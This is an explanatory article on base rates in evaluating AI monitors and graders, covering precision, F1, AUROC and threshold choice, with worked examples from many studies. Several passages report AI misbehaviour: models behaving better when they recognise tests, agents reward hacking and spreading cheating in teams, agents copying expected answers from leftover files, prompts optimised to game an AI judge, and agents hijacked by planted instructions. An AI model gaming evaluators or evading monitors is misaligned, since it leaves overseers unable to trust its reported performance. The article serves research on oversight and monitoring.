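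Another weakness of artificial tests is that models can often recognise them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether recorded conversations came from a test. It classified about 5% of both real and simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of runs from conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail less often in that test than in deployment.

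Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a way to bring benchmark scores closer to real rates. In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, they found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of outputs that pass or fail. They suggest weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

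They illustrate this with the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and the mix of requests in WildChat:

| Kind of request | Not refused | Share of requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column shows the results of applying the paper's formula to its inputs. The paper reports the equivalent of 1,150 per 100,000 requests for violence and 120 for sexual content, which don't follow from the formula. The violence figure is impossible because only 790 of every 100,000 requests involve violence.

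Weighting failure rates by each subject's share of traffic widens their range from ninefold to about 800-fold. But it assumes that a model fails as often on ordinary requests about a subject as on the benchmark's prompts, which people usually write to be difficult. For GPT-5.4 and violence, the formula would give the real rate only if prompts as hard as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts made up 0.08% of traffic. The formula therefore needs the share of requests that are as hard as the benchmark's, which is much more difficult to estimate than the share on the same subject. Weighting by subject also can't account for flaws such as lying about tools, which can occur in response to almost any request.

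### What moves a base rate

The rate of hateful content per 100,000 replies was 11.4 with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, so a base rate measured at launch can be out of date within weeks. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI changing the instructions it gives the model.

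Putting agents in teams can sharply raise the rate of cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see one another's submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some 34% of agents cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. A company that measured cheating only among agents working alone could therefore badly underestimate it in teams. Cheating would also cluster, so the rate per agent would differ widely from the rate per team.

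In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned.

**Filtering.** An evaluator sorts outputs into flagged and accepted groups with very different base rates of flaws. If the evaluator from the first section, with its 40% miss rate and 5% false alarm rate, reviews 100,000 items of which 1% are flawed, it flags 5,550 items, and 600 of these (10.8%) are flawed. The 94,450 items it accepts contain the other 400 flawed items, a base rate of 0.4%.

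A person who reviews the flagged items will see failures about 11 times as often as they occur in the whole stream. The only flaws among those items are ones the first evaluator caught, so testing a second evaluator on them would leave out the 400 that the first one missed.

**Optimising against an evaluator.** Developers often use an evaluator's verdicts to improve the system it judges, and this can change which flaws remain. Suppose the same evaluator judges 100 of an agent's outputs, 20 of them flawed, and so misses eight flaws and rejects four sound outputs. The agent then changes until all 20 flaws are of the kind that the evaluator misses:

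| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 20% | 20% |
| Outputs the evaluator accepts | 84% | 96% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are flawed | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 100% |

The pass rate has risen by 12 points and the miss rate has more than doubled, even though the work is no better and the evaluator has not changed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how optimising against an AI judge inflated scores in systems that review contracts and check legal compliance. One AI model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions, and the system kept the versions that scored best. Because the judge favoured certain stock terms, the rewritten instructions came to require a preamble full of them at the start of every explanation. The pass rate for the agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding defects. Wahi concludes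 that such a process learns what the judge accepts and exploits the differences between that and good work.

In another case, the agents copied the expected answers from files left over from earlier tests. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% for the same agent without access to the files. Wahi noticed because the expected answer to one of the cases was wrong, and no agent would have given it without copying. This is one engineer's account of test sets with 9 to 100 cases, mostly run once, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

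### AI graders did most of the counting

Almost all of these base rates come from AI graders. Every rate in OpenAI's study is the share of replies that a GPT-5 Thinking grader flagged, and the models tested belong to the same model family as the grader. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

Checking the forecasts against real use doesn't solve this, because the same graders produced both numbers. If the graders missed 40% of flaws both before and after release, the forecast and the observed rate would be too low by the same factor and would still match. The median error of 1.5 therefore measures how well the simulation predicts the graders' later verdicts.

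The true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones. A grader that flags 25 replies per 100,000 rarely raises false alarms on this traffic, since it can't wrongly flag more replies than it flags, but many of those 25 flags could still be wrong. If the grader's recall is 60%, the true rate is about 42 per 100,000 when every flag is right and about 8 when only one in five is. Correcting the published rate therefore requires good estimates of how often the grader misses flawed replies and how often it flags acceptable ones.

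Some categories also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if that reasoning treats the claim as false. If a later model stopped writing out such doubts, the reported rate would fall even if the model misled users just as often.

A second AI grader helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, and they say it may have been "marking its own homework" when it judged other OpenAI models. Switching to OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking. That rules out a quirk of one model, but both judges come from the same company and could share a preference.

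Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, each from a person who noticed something wrong. An AI model sorted the complaints into categories. The collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many sessions went without a complaint.

Tests can avoid the circularity by making the flaw detectable without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent has taken one. AI judges may also be reliable for the most obvious cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an AI judge with human reviewers and hidden tests, and found the judge highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming problems. Both studies, however, use tasks that give agents an opening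 to cheat, so they can show whether a grader counts cheating correctly but not how often agents cheat in real use.

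## What happens to a balanced F1 score when failures are rare?

The F1 score falls sharply, even if the evaluator makes decisions in the same way. A monitor that catches 90% of flaws and flags 10% of sound items scores 0.90 on a balanced benchmark, where half the items are flawed. Its score is 0.15 if 1% of items are flawed, and 0.018 if 0.1% are. Recalculating F1 at the real base rate shows the effect of false alarms, but the score then favours evaluators that let many flaws through.

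### Precision and F1 as functions of the base rate

Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. Out of all items, the evaluator correctly flags a share pr, wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f, and misses a share p(1 − r). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

F1 works out as twice the correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus both kinds of error:

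F1 = 2pr / (2pr + (1 − p)f + p(1 − r)) = 2pr / (pr + p + (1 − p)f)

The ratio of correct flags to false alarms shows why the base rate matters so much:

correct flags / false alarms = (r / f) × (p / (1 − p))

Here r / f depends only on the evaluator, and p / (1 − p) depends only on the stream of items. On a balanced benchmark, p / (1 − p) is 1, and at a base rate of 1% it is 1/99. An evaluator with nine correct flags per false alarm on the benchmark would therefore have eleven false alarms per correct flag in the stream.

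### Two monitors that swap places

Suppose Monitor A catches 60% of flaws and flags 1% of sound items, while Monitor B catches 90% of flaws and flags 10% of sound items.

| Base rate | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.75 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 38% | 0.46 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.10 | 0.9% | 0.018 |

Monitor B has the higher F1 on balanced data, but Monitor A overtakes it once the base rate drops below about 15%.

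Monitor B flags 10% of sound items, but this lowers its balanced F1 score only slightly because there is just one sound item for each flawed one. In a stream of 100,000 items with 1% of them flawed, Monitor B catches 900 flaws but raises 9,900 false alarms.

When failures are rare, F1 can reward leniency. In the same stream, Monitor A misses 400 of the 1,000 flaws and Monitor B misses only 100, yet Monitor A's F1 is three times as high. Monitor B catches 300 more flaws but raises 8,910 more false alarms, or about 30 per extra catch. F1 doesn't account for the harm each kind of error does, and Monitor B is still the better choice if a missed flaw does more than 30 times as much harm as a false alarm.

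The two monitors could be the same model with different thresholds. Under the bell-curve model from the first section, both have a d′ of about 2.6, so they separate flawed from sound items equally well. If a developer set such a monitor's threshold to maximise F1 at each base rate, the monitor would miss about 9% of flaws at a base rate of 50%, 53% at 1%, and 75% at 0.1%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case in which the more lenient of two graders got the higher F1. The graders judged 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a policy. One grader missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.45. The other missed 36 violations and raised 69 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.47.

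The researchers recommend choosing graders by balanced accuracy instead, which is (1 + r − f) / 2. It doesn't depend on the base rate, and it is higher for the grader that missed fewer violations (0.81, compared with 0.75). Their main argument is that a grader with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference between models. If two models' true failure rates differ by Δ, the rates measured by the grader will differ by (r − f) × Δ on average, and balanced accuracy rises with r − f.

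That argument leaves out random noise, which matters when failures are rare. Monitor B has a higher balanced accuracy than Monitor A, 0.90 to 0.80. But a team would need about three times as many items with Monitor B as with Monitor A to tell a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time, because Monitor B's false alarms add noise that obscures the difference. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, choosing the grader with the highest balanced accuracy identified the best one 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1. The simulated models failed on 1% to 50% of items, so rare failures had little influence on those results.

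### The argument from intrusion detection

The base-rate argument is older than AI evaluators. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. In its example, the computers at a small site log a million records a day. There are two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records.

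Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, lowering recall to 70% would reduce the share of real alarms only slightly, to 58%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be real even with perfect recall.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than misses, limit what intrusion detection software can do. Recall can't exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches half of all intrusions can at most double its correct alarms, while its false alarm rate could be a thousand times too high. Axelsson also expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

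The numbers are similar for AI monitors. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, the median kind of misbehaviour appeared in about 25 of every 100,000 replies. At that base rate, only about one in 445 of Monitor B's flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it could flag no more than one in 4,400 sound replies.

### When "acceptable" is the positive class

Many papers on graders calculate F1 for acceptable outputs instead of flawed ones. If a share q of outputs is acceptable, a grader that accepts everything has a precision of q and a recall of 1 for that class, so its F1 is 2q / (1 + q). If 95% of outputs are acceptable, its F1 is 0.97.

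The evaluator from the first section, which catches 60% of flaws and rejects 5% of sound work, would score 0.96 on the same outputs, lower than a grader that approves everything without reading it.

The share of accepted items that are sound makes a grader look better than it is by just as much. If 1% of items are flawed, a grader that accepts everything is correct on 99% of the items it accepts, and Monitor B is correct on 99.9%. Axelsson noted the same effect in intrusion detection, where the absence of an alarm nearly always means that nothing is wrong, even if the detector is poor.

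When the flaw is the positive class, a balanced benchmark has the opposite weakness, because an evaluator that flags everything still gets an F1 of 0.667, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows how misleading that can be. Monitors see the opening steps of a plan, each harmless on its own, and predict whether the plan will end in an unethical act. In one plan, steps such as revising the weights in an admissions rubric prepare for selecting favoured applicants. The smallest Qwen3 model had an F1 score of 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it almost certainly flagged everything. GPT-4o raised no false alarms in four of the five areas but averaged only 0.613 because it missed half or more of the unethical plans.

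### Precision at a stated base rate

*PreAct-Bench* also reports precision at a base rate of 8%, the approximate share of malicious queries in public chat data. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. In their example, only 44% of the flags from a detector with Monitor B's error rates would be correct.

The last column of this table is calculated from the reported miss rate and precision:

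| Monitor | Balanced F1 | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | F1 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.84 | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 30.8% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.80 | 26.8% | 89.2% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B Instruct | 0.73 | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.46 | 62.1% | 89.6% | 0.53 |

Gemma 3 has the best balanced F1 but the worst F1 when 8% of plans are unethical. At that rate it scores lower than even gpt-oss-120b, which misses more than four times as many unethical plans. None of the seven models in the paper's main comparison had both a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, a standard the researchers considered lenient.

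GPT-5.4's precision was perfect because it raised no false alarms on the benchmark's sound plans. But there were at most about 1,000 of those plans, so its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision could then be as low as 19%.

Even 8% is a high base rate for many deployments. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go beyond what they should do, reports that an AI judge had a recall of 95.4%, a false alarm rate of 5.6% and a precision of 60%. That precision is for the test set's base rate of 8.1%, which the paper describes as realistic. With the same error rates, the judge's precision would be 15% at a base rate of 1%.

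In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that check an agent's tool calls for signs that someone has redirected it. They first audited eleven earlier evaluations. In the test sets that mixed attacked and normal sessions, 16% to 86% of samples were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share.

The researchers then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One simple statistical model had an AUROC of 0.88. At a threshold fixed on its training data, it caught 77.1% of attacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the rest. Those rates would give an F1 of 0.79 on balanced data. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each attack caught.

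Most of these low-prevalence figures come from applying the formula to benchmark error rates. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula against real outcomes. They used a price-move detector rather than an AI evaluator. It scans stock-futures prices for sudden moves that should mark official economic announcements, and published calendars show whether each detection is real.

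The researchers ran the detector on three sets of dates. These miss and false alarm counts imply the following error rates:

| Dates searched | Base rate | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank meetings | 100% | 90% | Unmeasurable | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 68% | 31% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 66% | 35% | 18.3% |

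Averaging the detector's results on the first two sets would suggest a precision of 95.5% on the third, but the actual precision was 18.3%. Over four-fifths of the announcements it detected had never happened. A scaling error caused the detector to fire on about a third of ordinary price movements. Testing on the central bank dates couldn't reveal this error because every date had a real announcement.

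The formula predicted a precision of 17.7% for the third set, close to the actual figure. Huang and colleagues used the recall measured on that same set, so this wasn't a pure forecast. With the average recall from the other two sets, the prediction would have been about 20%, still much closer to the actual precision than 95.5%.

### Why AUROC does not move

AUROC depends only on how flawed items score relative to sound ones. Adding more sound items of the same kind doesn't change how they score, so AUROC stays the same. This makes it useful for comparing evaluators across test sets with different base rates, but it can't show how many flags will be correct.

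*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical defence against callers who use a faked voice or face. The defence stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% if 0.1% are, and 0.9% if 0.01% are, while its AUROC is the same in all three cases. If it interrupted only 0.1% of legitimate calls, its precision at the 0.1% base rate would rise to 47.4%.

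AUROC also gives most of its weight to false alarm rates that are too high to tolerate. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false alarm rate above 1% keeps precision below about 9%, even with perfect recall. False alarm rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range AUROC averages over.

Suppose an evaluator ranks 1% of sound items as more suspicious than every flawed item, and ranks all other sound items as less suspicious than every flawed item. Its AUROC is 0.99. But in a set of 100,000 items with 100 flaws, it must flag 999 sound items before it catches a single flaw, so its precision cannot exceed about 9%.

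Two evaluators with almost the same AUROC can flag normal runs at very different rates. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly released prompt that has a model check whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. On recorded agent runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the released flagging rule, Llama flagged 17.3% of normal runs and Claude flagged 3.8%. If 2% of runs were attacks, precision would be 9.6% for Llama and 32% for Claude.

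One alternative is to fix the false alarm rate and report recall at that rate. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) do this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* because F1 depends on how common misuse is in a benchmark, which the benchmark's designers decide. They allow a false alarm rate of up to 10%, which is too high for rare failures. At a base rate of 1%, even a monitor with perfect recall would have a precision of only 9% if its false alarm rate were 10%.

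### Do recall and the false alarm rate stay fixed?

All these calculations assume that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same when the base rate changes. That assumption holds if failures are rarer only because there are more sound items of the same kind. In practice, moving from a benchmark to a deployment also changes what the items are like.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the type of sound item. The simple model tested by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 11.8% of ordinary sound sessions, but 38.7% of those that the benchmark's designers had made hard to classify. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all sound sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. Similarly, most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tested flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which an agent had correctly refused a harmful request.

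The false alarm rate can also vary between benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of normal runs on AgentDojo but 31.3% of sound sessions on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would therefore be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. Unfamiliar tools had an even larger effect on detectors that Abbasi and colleagues had trained to recognise particular tools. When the researchers hid all tool names, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

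A benchmark can also make precision look too low, because designers often include sound items that resemble flawed ones, and these may be uncommon in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues therefore advise estimating precision from the false alarm rate on typical traffic. If Monitor B flagged 0.5% of ordinary items instead of 10%, its precision at a 1% base rate would be about 65% instead of 8%.

Recall is also less stable than the formula implies. It ranged from 66% to 90% across the three settings in the study by Huang and colleagues. For AI evaluators, recall may fall as failures become rarer, because stronger agents make mistakes that are harder to catch.

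The formula is still the right way to combine the numbers, but the false alarm rate should come from deployment data wherever possible. When failures are rare, the share of items flagged gives a low upper bound on that rate without any labelling, as it did for OpenAI's graders. If 1% of items are failures and a monitor flags 0.5% of all items, its false alarm rate is at most 0.51%. Flag counts give no such bound on the miss rate, because estimating it requires finding flaws among the items the monitor accepted.

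### What to report

A benchmark for an evaluator should report recall and the false alarm rate separately, with a confidence interval for each. Readers can then calculate precision, F1 or expected harm at their own base rate. They can't do this from an F1 score alone, because many combinations of recall and false alarm rate produce the same F1.

Confidence intervals matter most when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose the figures for Monitors A and B came from a benchmark with 500 flawed and 500 sound items. Monitor A would have raised five false alarms, so the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate would run from 0.3% to 2.3%. Monitor B would have raised 50, for an interval of 7.5% to 13%. The intervals for recall would be 56% to 64% for Monitor A and 87% to 92% for Monitor B.

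The report should also translate these rates into what a user would see, over a range of plausible base rates. For 100,000 items, the two monitors would produce:

| Base rate | Monitor | Missed flaws | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 4,000 | 900 | 87% (74–95%) |
| 10% | B | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50% (44–57%) |
| 1% | A | 400 | 990 | 38% (21–65%) |
| 1% | B | 100 | 9,900 | 8.3% (6.5–11%) |
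| 0.1% | A | 40 | 999 | 5.7% (2.5–16%) |
| 0.1% | B | 10 | 9,990 | 0.9% (0.7–1.2%) |

The precision ranges reflect only uncertainty about the false alarm rate. Even so, at a 1% base rate, the benchmark can't show whether a fifth or nearly two-thirds of Monitor A's flags would be correct.

Narrowing those ranges takes many more sound items. If an evaluator raises no false alarms on n sound items, its false alarm rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that a monitor flags fewer than one in 4,400 sound replies would therefore take about 13,000 sound replies with no false alarms. The report should list the kinds of sound items tested. Abbasi and colleagues recommend giving the false alarm rate for each kind.

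## Where should the threshold for flagging be set?

An evaluator should flag an item when accepting it would do more harm, on average, than flagging it. The right threshold depends on the base rate and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so a threshold chosen on a balanced benchmark rarely suits a deployment where failures are rare. Teams often use simpler rules, such as maximising F1 or filling a fixed number of review slots. Each rule implies a relative weight for misses and false alarms, which nobody may have chosen deliberately.

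### The cost rule

Suppose an item has probability q of being flawed. Let C_miss be the cost of accepting a flawed item and C_fa the cost of flagging a sound one. Accepting the item costs q × C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q) × C_fa. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

q > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If missing a flaw is 99 times as harmful as raising a false alarm, the evaluator should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being flawed.

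Many evaluators give a score instead of a probability. What matters then is the score's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often flawed items get that score than sound ones do. By Bayes' rule, q / (1 − q) equals the likelihood ratio times p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. The rule becomes

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_fa / C_miss)

On a balanced benchmark with equal costs, the right side is 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, it is 999 × (C_fa / C_miss), which equals 1 only if a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm. A team that keeps its benchmark threshold in such a deployment is in effect assuming that cost ratio.

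The table shows the best threshold's results for an evaluator with a d′ of 2.6, like Monitors A and B in the previous section, on 100,000 items of which 100 are flawed:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flaws missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 4 |
| 10 | 68 | 107 |
| 100 | 34 | 1,440 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9,700 |

A high miss rate can therefore be the right choice when failures are rare. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the errors at the best threshold are equivalent to about 790 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for accepting everything and about 9,800 for the threshold from the balanced benchmark (last row).

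The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, detailed accounts came with extra strictness. With an even mix of sound and flawed recommendations, that strictness was worthwhile only if a miss was at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% of recommendations were flawed, the same change in error rates would be worthwhile only if a miss was at least about 1,500 times as harmful.

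Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that it is easy to make the mistake of measuring the costs of outcomes from different baselines. Reviewing a flagged item takes the same time whether or not the item is flawed. If a review costs R and a missed flaw does harm H, then C_fa is R, but C_miss is H − R because a miss avoids the cost of the review. The rule then simplifies to q > R / H. With a $5 review and $5,000 of damage, the threshold is a 0.1% probability of a flaw.

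The consequences of an error can also differ between items. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the transaction. Likewise, a monitor should need less evidence to stop an agent from deleting a database than from deleting a temporary file.

Elkan shows how to convert an evaluator's probabilities from one base rate to another, provided they are right for the first. The conversion multiplies the odds of a flaw by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. A 90% chance of a flaw on balanced data becomes about 0.9% at a base rate of 0.1%. Like the precision formula in the previous section, the conversion assumes that only the proportions of flawed and sound items have changed.

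Putting the base rate in the prompt is a poor substitute for this calculation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave six open-weight models different base rates and had them judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The base models adjusted their odds too little, and most of the versions trained as assistants adjusted them too much.

### Maximising F1

If an evaluator's probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the evaluator can reach, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of flawed items. Flagging one more item, with probability q of being flawed, adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1.

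Setting this cut-off equal to the one in the cost rule shows that, under F1, a miss counts as much as (2 − F1) / F1 false alarms. For the evaluator with a d′ of 2.6, that is 1.2 false alarms on balanced data, 2.9 at a base rate of 1% and about 6 at 0.1%. This weight rises as flaws become rarer and falls as the evaluator improves, but it doesn't depend on how much harm a flaw does.

Lipton and colleagues point out two odd consequences of maximising F1. First, whether to flag an item depends on the rest of the batch. An item with a 10% chance of being flawed gets flagged if it is the most likely in the batch to be flawed, but not if all the others have a 50% chance. Second, an evaluator that gives every item the same probability gets its best F1 by flagging everything, however rare flaws are. Maximising F1 is therefore riskiest for the kinds of flaw an evaluator can't recognise.

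### Capping the false alarm rate

A team can instead decide how many false alarms it can tolerate and catch as many flaws as possible within that limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to do this with n sound items from the deployment. The team picks the strictest threshold for which

(sound items flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

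With 1,000 sound items and a 1% limit on wrongly flagging them, the threshold can flag at most nine. This is a conformal method, meaning that its guarantee comes from counting past items and doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples of items. A more cautious version holds with a chosen level of confidence but catches fewer flaws.

The cautious version needs many sound cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that setting any threshold for a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent sound cases. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% limit and about 3,000 for 0.1%. With only the minimum number, the threshold has to be set at the score of the most suspicious sound case, which may be too high to catch many failures.

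It also matters whether the limit on false flags applies to steps or to whole tasks. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of flagging each sound step, it flags 40% of sound ten-step tasks and 64% of sound twenty-step tasks.

Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would obey an instruction planted by an attacker. Two thresholds meant to keep false alarms at 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the threshold meant to keep false alarms at 5%, caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

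Language models add a further difficulty because they tend to give round numbers. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked two models for the probability that an email was phishing. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o only ten. The researchers counted both phishing and spam as flaws, and looked for thresholds that would flag at most 1% of legitimate emails:

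| Evaluator | How they set the threshold | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Tuned on a validation set | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Tuned on a validation set | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | Conformal | 0.5% | 73.2% |

GPT-4o produced so few distinct scores that one threshold broke the limit and the next missed almost half of the unwanted emails. Averaging three runs at a higher temperature produced 105 distinct scores and a better compromise.

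A limit on the false alarm rate can be wrong even if the evaluator stays within it. When failures are rare, a false alarm rate of 1% can still produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad false alarms are compared with missed failures.

### Capping the miss rate

The same counting method can limit misses if it uses flawed items instead of sound ones. But a team whose system rarely fails has few flawed items to use. A 10% limit requires at least nine known flaws, and a 1% limit requires 99. With fewer, the only threshold that satisfies the formula is one that flags everything. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes this problem in medical triage, where no patient can be released as low-risk when there are too few known cases.

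A threshold that keeps misses low can also produce a very high rate of false alarms. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) had small models judge whether a scene made a request unsafe. In one example, a user standing on a railway track asked for camera settings to photograph moving trains. A conformal threshold on the averaged scores of two models kept the miss rate at 9–11% on five benchmarks, close to its 10% target, but let through only 20–65% of the safe scenes.

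### Filling the review slots

If reviewers can check 1,000 items a week, an obvious rule is to send them the 1,000 most suspicious. When their time is fixed, ranking items by the probability of a flaw times the harm it would cause makes the best use of it. But a team that treats everything below the cut as safe can miss many flaws. Reviewers could check every flawed item if there were only 100 among 100,000, but if a faulty update raised the number to 5,000, 4,000 would go unreviewed even with a perfect evaluator.

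Any threshold that depends on the rest of the batch has this weakness. Barrios and Barrios also tested a threshold set at each batch's average score, which needs no labels and worked fairly well when half the scenes were unsafe. When every scene was unsafe, it missed 37–51% of them, because some scenes always score below average. For the same reason, it would flag many scenes in an entirely safe batch.

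### When the scores shift

A threshold that is right for one set of items can be wrong for another, because the same score can represent different evidence in each. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The evaluators scored answers more generously in languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Hebrew. When a single threshold accepted half of all answers, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. The gaps were 14 to 33 points for two further models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B.

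The usual test of such evaluators, whether they prefer the better of two answers, doesn't reveal the problem. One model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

A separate threshold for each language would help with ordinary text but would be open to abuse. In one test, a language detector labelled 44% of prompts with Hindi content wrapped in English as English. The more lenient English threshold then applied to them, which raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

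Adding an explanation to an answer can have a similar effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models check answers to questions about images. When a short justification accompanied the answer, the average miss rate rose from 58% to 70% and the false alarm rate fell from 23% to 13%. The models' ability to separate right from wrong answers showed no clear change, but the criterion moved about 0.4 towards accepting. A threshold set on bare answers would therefore be too lax once the system started adding explanations. In the restaurant experiment, accounts of checking had moved the criterion the other way, so a team can't assume which way it will move.

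A stricter threshold can also concentrate false alarms on one kind of item. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tightened several graders until each accepted only 35% of a model's answers to factual questions. The graders then accepted 54–92% of correct answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13–45% of correct answers about the capitals of former states. One grader gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right as the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the grader's threshold had risen to 98%. A model trained on that grader's verdicts learned to answer "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had known, a change that was not visible in its accuracy or overall refusal rate.

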